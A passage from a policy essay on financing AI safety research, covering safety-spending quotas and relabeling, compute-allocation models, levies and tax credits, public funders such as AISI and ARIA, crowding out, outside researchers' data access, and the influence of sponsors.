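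A firm can meet such a quota by relabeling research it already does. For example, a firm with a research budget of $9 billion might spend $400 million on what it calls safety and need to reach $3 billion. It already spends $1.6 billion on preference training and $1 billion on making its coding agents reliable. Both could reasonably count as safety work, so the firm can meet the quota by including them in the total.

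Outsiders would have trouble objecting, because much of that work does make models safer. Ren and colleagues showed that some safety benchmarks closely follow general ability, so good results wouldn't prove that the money had bought anything beyond gains in general ability. A regulator could count only research that no customer would pay for, but then a firm would have less reason to pursue useful work that also improved its product.

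Computing power is in some ways easier to monitor than budgets. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites work showing that outsiders can measure how much computing a company uses, and that cloud providers can tell whether it is used to train models or serve customers. Distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder. The AI Futures Project has proposed a minimum share for "transparent" safety research, which would at least let other scientists see what a firm had counted as safety research.

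Gan models a firm that uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety, and asks which of these uses should be cut. The regulator in the model wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe without harming customers too much or delaying progress by more than a year.

If the extra computing for safety is taken from serving customers, more capable AI arrives on the same dates as before. If it is taken from capability research, progress slows. Halving the computing for that research cuts its speed to about 71% of what it was, because speed rises less than proportionally with computing. Safety researchers then get more time before each advance, but people spend longer with systems that are already dangerous, and customers wait longer for better ones.

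In the main scenario, the regulator lets customers lose the equivalent of about two months of normal use and devotes the most resources to safety early, since early knowledge reduces every later danger. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a less alarming assumption. Letting the regulator also take computing from capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

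Gan calculates that once capability research takes more than 64% of a firm's computing, leaving customers a small share, the firm loses less by taking computing from that research than by cutting back on service. One AI company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the company should slow its capability research before it cuts back on service.

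A rule that fixes only the safety share would let the firm choose whether to take that share from capability research or from customers. In a race, the firm would probably protect its capability research and give customers slower answers. The AI Futures Project's plan also includes a minimum share for customers, so more of the safety share would have to come from capability research.

These percentages are based on the same AI Futures Project scenario as Gan's estimates for racing firms, and they assume that firms use the computing for real safety research. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by setting a constant share before knowing how well safety research works, unless that research also makes AI more capable, as product work relabeled as safety research would.

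### Taxes and tax credits

A levy would take control of the money away from the firm. Gan notes that Jones ends his paper on safety spending by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, should pay for safety research. The tax would fund topics with no private return and make racing slightly more expensive. A 1% levy on the roughly $800 billion of computing that Anthropic has committed to buy would raise about $8 billion over the life of those contracts.

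A simple levy on computing would tax a hospital's diagnostic system and a dangerous training run at the same rate. It would also tax safety experiments unless the government exempted them, and an exemption would give firms a reason to relabel other work as safety research. Firms might also move their computing to countries without the tax. The revenue would help only if the government spent it on research that firms neglect.

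A tax credit lowers the price of research instead. If the government refunds a share c of each dollar, the firm in the earlier model keeps spending until another dollar saves it only 1 − c dollars, so its spending becomes

r* = k·ln(p0·X / [k·(1 − c)])

In the catastrophe illustration, a 50% credit raises the firm's spending from $2.3 billion to $3 billion, and it takes a 90% credit to reach society's $4.6 billion. In the political harm illustration, the firm spends nothing without a credit, $0.7 billion with a 50% credit, and the full $4.6 billion only with a 99% credit.

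The existing US research tax credit doesn't favor safety research, because it also lowers the cost of research that makes AI more capable. A special credit for safety research would need an official definition of it, and every firm would have a financial reason to make other work fit that definition. If the credit covered 90% or 99% of the cost, the public would pay for nearly all the research, while the firm would still choose the topics and could keep the results to itself.

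## Safety research funded or done outside the firms

If the public pays for nearly all of a safety research project, as it would under a 90% tax credit, it can also choose the topic and publish the results. Governments and donors do this by funding public institutes, universities and nonprofits. Such research doesn't have to earn a private return, so it can address harm to voters and other outsiders as well as catastrophe. But this funding is small compared with what AI firms spend, and outside researchers often rely on those firms for models, data and computing power.

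### Who pays, and how much

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models and does its own research. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The government's science department planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government added £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, the new money would bring AISI's budget to £100 million a year.

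AISI also leads the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems do what people intend. More than 800 groups applied and 60 received money, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The £27 million fund averages about £450,000 per project. One grant went to economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere who study rules and incentives for AI systems. Another went to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. AISI first expected to open another round in the summer of 2026, but later said it was unlikely to run a similar program that year.

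A second British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is spending £59 million on mathematical tools for proving that software and control systems written by AI work correctly, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

The American counterpart to AISI is a center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) proposed raising the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June to write the center into law. The bill would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, though Congress normally has to approve the money separately.

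Private donors contribute too, including Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization that is among the Alignment Project's backers, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research moving from universities to AI companies and to nonprofits that have more money and can act faster. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the White House's science adviser expects total federal research funding to fall in 2027, which may also leave American universities with less federal money.

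The table converts pounds at $1.33. The rows overlap, because AISI and ARIA both support the Alignment Project.

| Funder or program | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, before the extra £120 million | £60 million ($80 million) | Each year to 2029/30 |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million ($78 million) | Whole program |
| Alignment Project | £27 million ($36 million) | First round |
| US center at NIST | $11 million | One year, before the proposed increase |

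Firms don't publish comparable figures. Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at four firms. If each cost $1 million a year, together they would cost $373 million, more than four times AISI's planned annual budget, not counting computing power. Computer Weekly reported that Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat peer, said the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion in total this year. That is more than £8,000 for every pound in AISI's planned budget, though much of it presumably pays for data centers rather than research.

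### Choosing what to fund

The economic argument suggests that outside funders should pay for research that is worth its cost to society but that firms won't do. ARIA has a similar rule that a program's goal must be "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention", according to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*.

ARIA had planned to give one team £18 million, a sum listed in DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), to develop the machine learning its proof tools would need. It canceled the competition for the money shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the program's director, David Dalrymple, explained that he now expected many of the necessary capabilities "to come online soon by default." ARIA instead put its effort into the proof tools, which it will give away, and later into using them for cybersecurity.

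The new choice is harder to defend under the same rule, because businesses already pay for cybersecurity. Dalrymple also expected AI companies to train their next models on ARIA's tools, which would make the models better at writing provably correct code. If the tools are that useful, a firm might have paid for them. ARIA could use Arrow's reasoning to defend the choice, since a firm that built and shared such tools would collect only part of their value. A firm that built them only for its own use would probably not protect power grids or water systems.

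Funders can also guess wrong about what firms will do, as Delaney and colleagues did about research on deliberately misbehaving models. Short grants would let a funder move on once firms take up a topic, but they are a poor fit for theoretical research, which may take many years.

Testing is an exception. A public institute that repeats a firm's own safety test may learn nothing new, yet regulators and customers can trust the result more because the institute doesn't sell the model.

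### When public money replaces the firm's own

An outside funder may end up subsidizing the firms if it pays for safety research they would have done anyway. Commercial incentives lead a firm to fund safety research until another dollar would earn more elsewhere. If someone else does part of that research and publishes it, the firm can spend less and still get the same benefit, an effect economists call crowding out.

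Suppose a donor spends $10 million on making coding agents more reliable, and firms respond by cutting $8 million from their own work on the problem. Total research on reliability rises by only $2 million, so each extra dollar of research costs the donor $5. The firms may spend the $8 million they saved on making their models more capable. If the donor had instead paid for a study of AI's effects on voters that no firm would fund, total research on that topic would have risen by the full $10 million.

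The earlier model of safety spending gives the same result on a larger scale. In the catastrophe illustration, the firm wants $2.3 billion of research in total. If a government contributes $100 million of the same research, the firm cuts its own spending by $100 million and the risk doesn't change. In the political harm illustration, the firm spends nothing, so it has no spending to cut. $100 million of public research then lowers the chance of harm from 10% to about 9% and saves society an expected $9.5 billion.

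Real firms may not cut back this neatly. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research funding leads to £2 of extra private research in the long run. But that is an average across all fields of science, and a company that builds on a public safety finding might use it to make its models more capable. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a developer with more resources will spend more on safety if further gains in capability become harder to get. If so, some of the $8 million might go back into other safety work. Redwood expects the effect to be weaker in practice because advances spread between companies.

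Outside research can also change how much danger a firm believes there is. A public study showing that the danger was much greater than a firm had thought could, like a serious incident, lead the firm to spend far more on research than the study cost.

techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) says the trade association asked the government for more AISI funding. Its members may value good public science, or they may want taxpayers to pay for tests that the companies would otherwise have to run.

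Some people go further and argue that outsiders shouldn't prevent small, visible accidents, because these accidents push firms and governments to act. But the accidents hurt people, and nobody can guarantee that the next one will be small or that governments will respond well. The argument also doesn't apply to research that has little effect on today's accidents, such as work on how countries could check that others are obeying an AI treaty.

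### Could free safety research make things worse?

*When is AI safety research harmful* points out that safety research could do harm if a firm accepts more risk than society should and the research brings the risk just under the firm's limit. Suppose a firm would earn $50 billion from a new system and lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe. It will release the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. Society would gain $100 billion, including the firm's profit, but would lose $10 trillion in a catastrophe, so it should accept the system only if the chance is below 1%. At a 6% chance, the firm would wait. If free research cuts the chance to 4%, the firm will release the system, and society will face an expected loss of $400 billion for a gain of $100 billion.

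This depends on the firm being willing to wait. If competition would have made it release the system at 6% anyway, the same research saves society an expected $200 billion. The race models suggest that the second case is common, although OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a firm sometimes holds back.

Another worry is that only careful firms will adopt a new precaution. If it slows them down, careless firms could take the lead, and the average safety of the leading systems might fall even though the research was good. Researchers therefore have reason to look for precautions that take little time or computing power, which careless firms are less likely to refuse. Regulation can also narrow the gap between careful and careless firms. EU law requires tests that reflect the state of the art, so a better test from a public institute may become binding on companies that would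 never have chosen it.

### What outsiders can't see

Outside researchers usually get a model when everyone else does, too late to delay its release. Even then, most can only send the model questions and read its answers. They can study the weights of openly released models, but those models may behave differently from a firm's best models. Getting enough computing power is also a problem, since experiments on training need far more of it than experiments on a finished chatbot. The Alignment Project offers its researchers cloud computing for this reason.

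Usage records would help most with political harm, because a test can show that a model is persuasive but not who uses it to persuade whom. AI companies also release very little about how their models are used in other businesses' products. Strauss and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing individual users, covered only people using Anthropic's own app. It left out business customers, who might well include the people running a misleading political campaign.

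Strauss and colleagues propose that firms running high-risk applications give outsiders three kinds of information through a secure connection:

- records of what happens in use, with random noise added to the data so that nobody can single out one person
- logs of how the system processed each request
- a description of the model version, its training and its known limits

Approved academics would receive limited samples. Accredited auditors would see more but would have to sign confidentiality agreements. Regulators could demand whatever they needed. Researchers could then link a harmful pattern, such as a chatbot leading users towards extreme content, to a particular version of the model.

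Privacy is a serious objection to sharing chatbot conversations with outside researchers. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and removing names may not protect them. In 2006 AOL published the searches of about 650,000 people with names replaced by numbers, and reporters soon identified one of them from her searches. Adding random noise protects people better when researchers want totals, but it makes rare events harder to find, and these may be the most dangerous.

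Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and attackers could learn from their records which tricks work. A company that expected outsiders to read its logs might keep fewer of them, much as a company that fears lawsuits might avoid testing. Strauss and colleagues therefore propose a safe harbor for companies, meaning protection from liability if they follow the rules. They compare it to American banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them from civil suits when they report in good faith. But those reports stay secret, and research on public risks is most useful when researchers can publish it.

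Researchers also need protection, because trying to make a chatbot misbehave can violate the company's terms of use, which gives the company grounds to close their accounts or threaten to sue. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who studied political advertising with data from volunteers, saying it did so to protect users' privacy. In 2024 more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies not to punish good-faith safety testing. A law would protect researchers better than a company's promise, which the company can withdraw.

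### Access in 2026

Governments now get early access to some models, mostly because firms allow it. AISI says it has priority access to top models. In the United States, a June 2 executive order directed agencies to develop a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

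A bill introduced on November 10 would make such reviews compulsory. Developers would have to show the National Security Agency their most powerful models and explain how they had trained and tested them. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release.

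These reviews could catch a dangerous model, but a political scientist couldn't learn from them how campaigns use it afterwards. Strauss and colleagues' plan mostly covers that later stage, and no law described here gives independent researchers the access they propose. The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted the month before ChatGPT came out, comes closest in purpose because it lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines.

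### When AI firms pay for outside research

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the fund, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it. The British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab depends on firms even more, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Credits may cost a firm less than their face value, and the lab can spend them only on that firm's products. Relying on these credits might make the lab hesitate to publish findings that would embarrass a supplier.

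There is little evidence that AI companies' money changes researchers' findings. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla reported in 2021 that more than half of the AI faculty they could trace at four leading universities had received funding from large technology companies. This shows that the funding is widespread, but not that it affects findings. Companies have more direct control through partnerships in which academics typically need the company's approval to publish, as Strauss and colleagues note.

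There is better evidence of sponsors' influence on research in medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed research on drugs and medical devices for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. Studies with company sponsors were 27% more likely than others to report that a treatment worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Bias may not explain all of the difference, because companies might sponsor trials of more promising treatments. Alice Fabbri and colleagues found in a 2018 review that companies also tended to steer research towards products and activities they could sell. A sponsor could influence AI research in the same way, without changing any results, by funding work on making agents reliable but not studies of surveillance.

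The Alignment Project has some protection against this. Its money comes from many sources, and outside experts and a separate board reviewed the full proposals. It funded Bengio's alternative to the systems its sponsors sell, which a firm protecting its products would have little reason to support. However, Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, sits on the project's advisory board. A sponsor that disliked the results could also decline to pay again, which a compulsory levy would prevent.

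Governments have interests of their own. NIST (2026) listed five aims for its AI center, covering the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, and security. The list did not include elections or human rights. By October the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration reportedly planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a summary on the news aggregator Head Topics, said the center had also stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. It quoted critics who feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to favor the industry.

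Britain also narrowed its institute's remit in February 2025, when the government renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A researcher who studies how AI affects political rights may therefore find that neither the firms nor the main public institutes want to fund the work. Having several independent funders makes it less likely that all of them will drop the same topic. For example, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability in 2025, but AISI still funded experiments on it.
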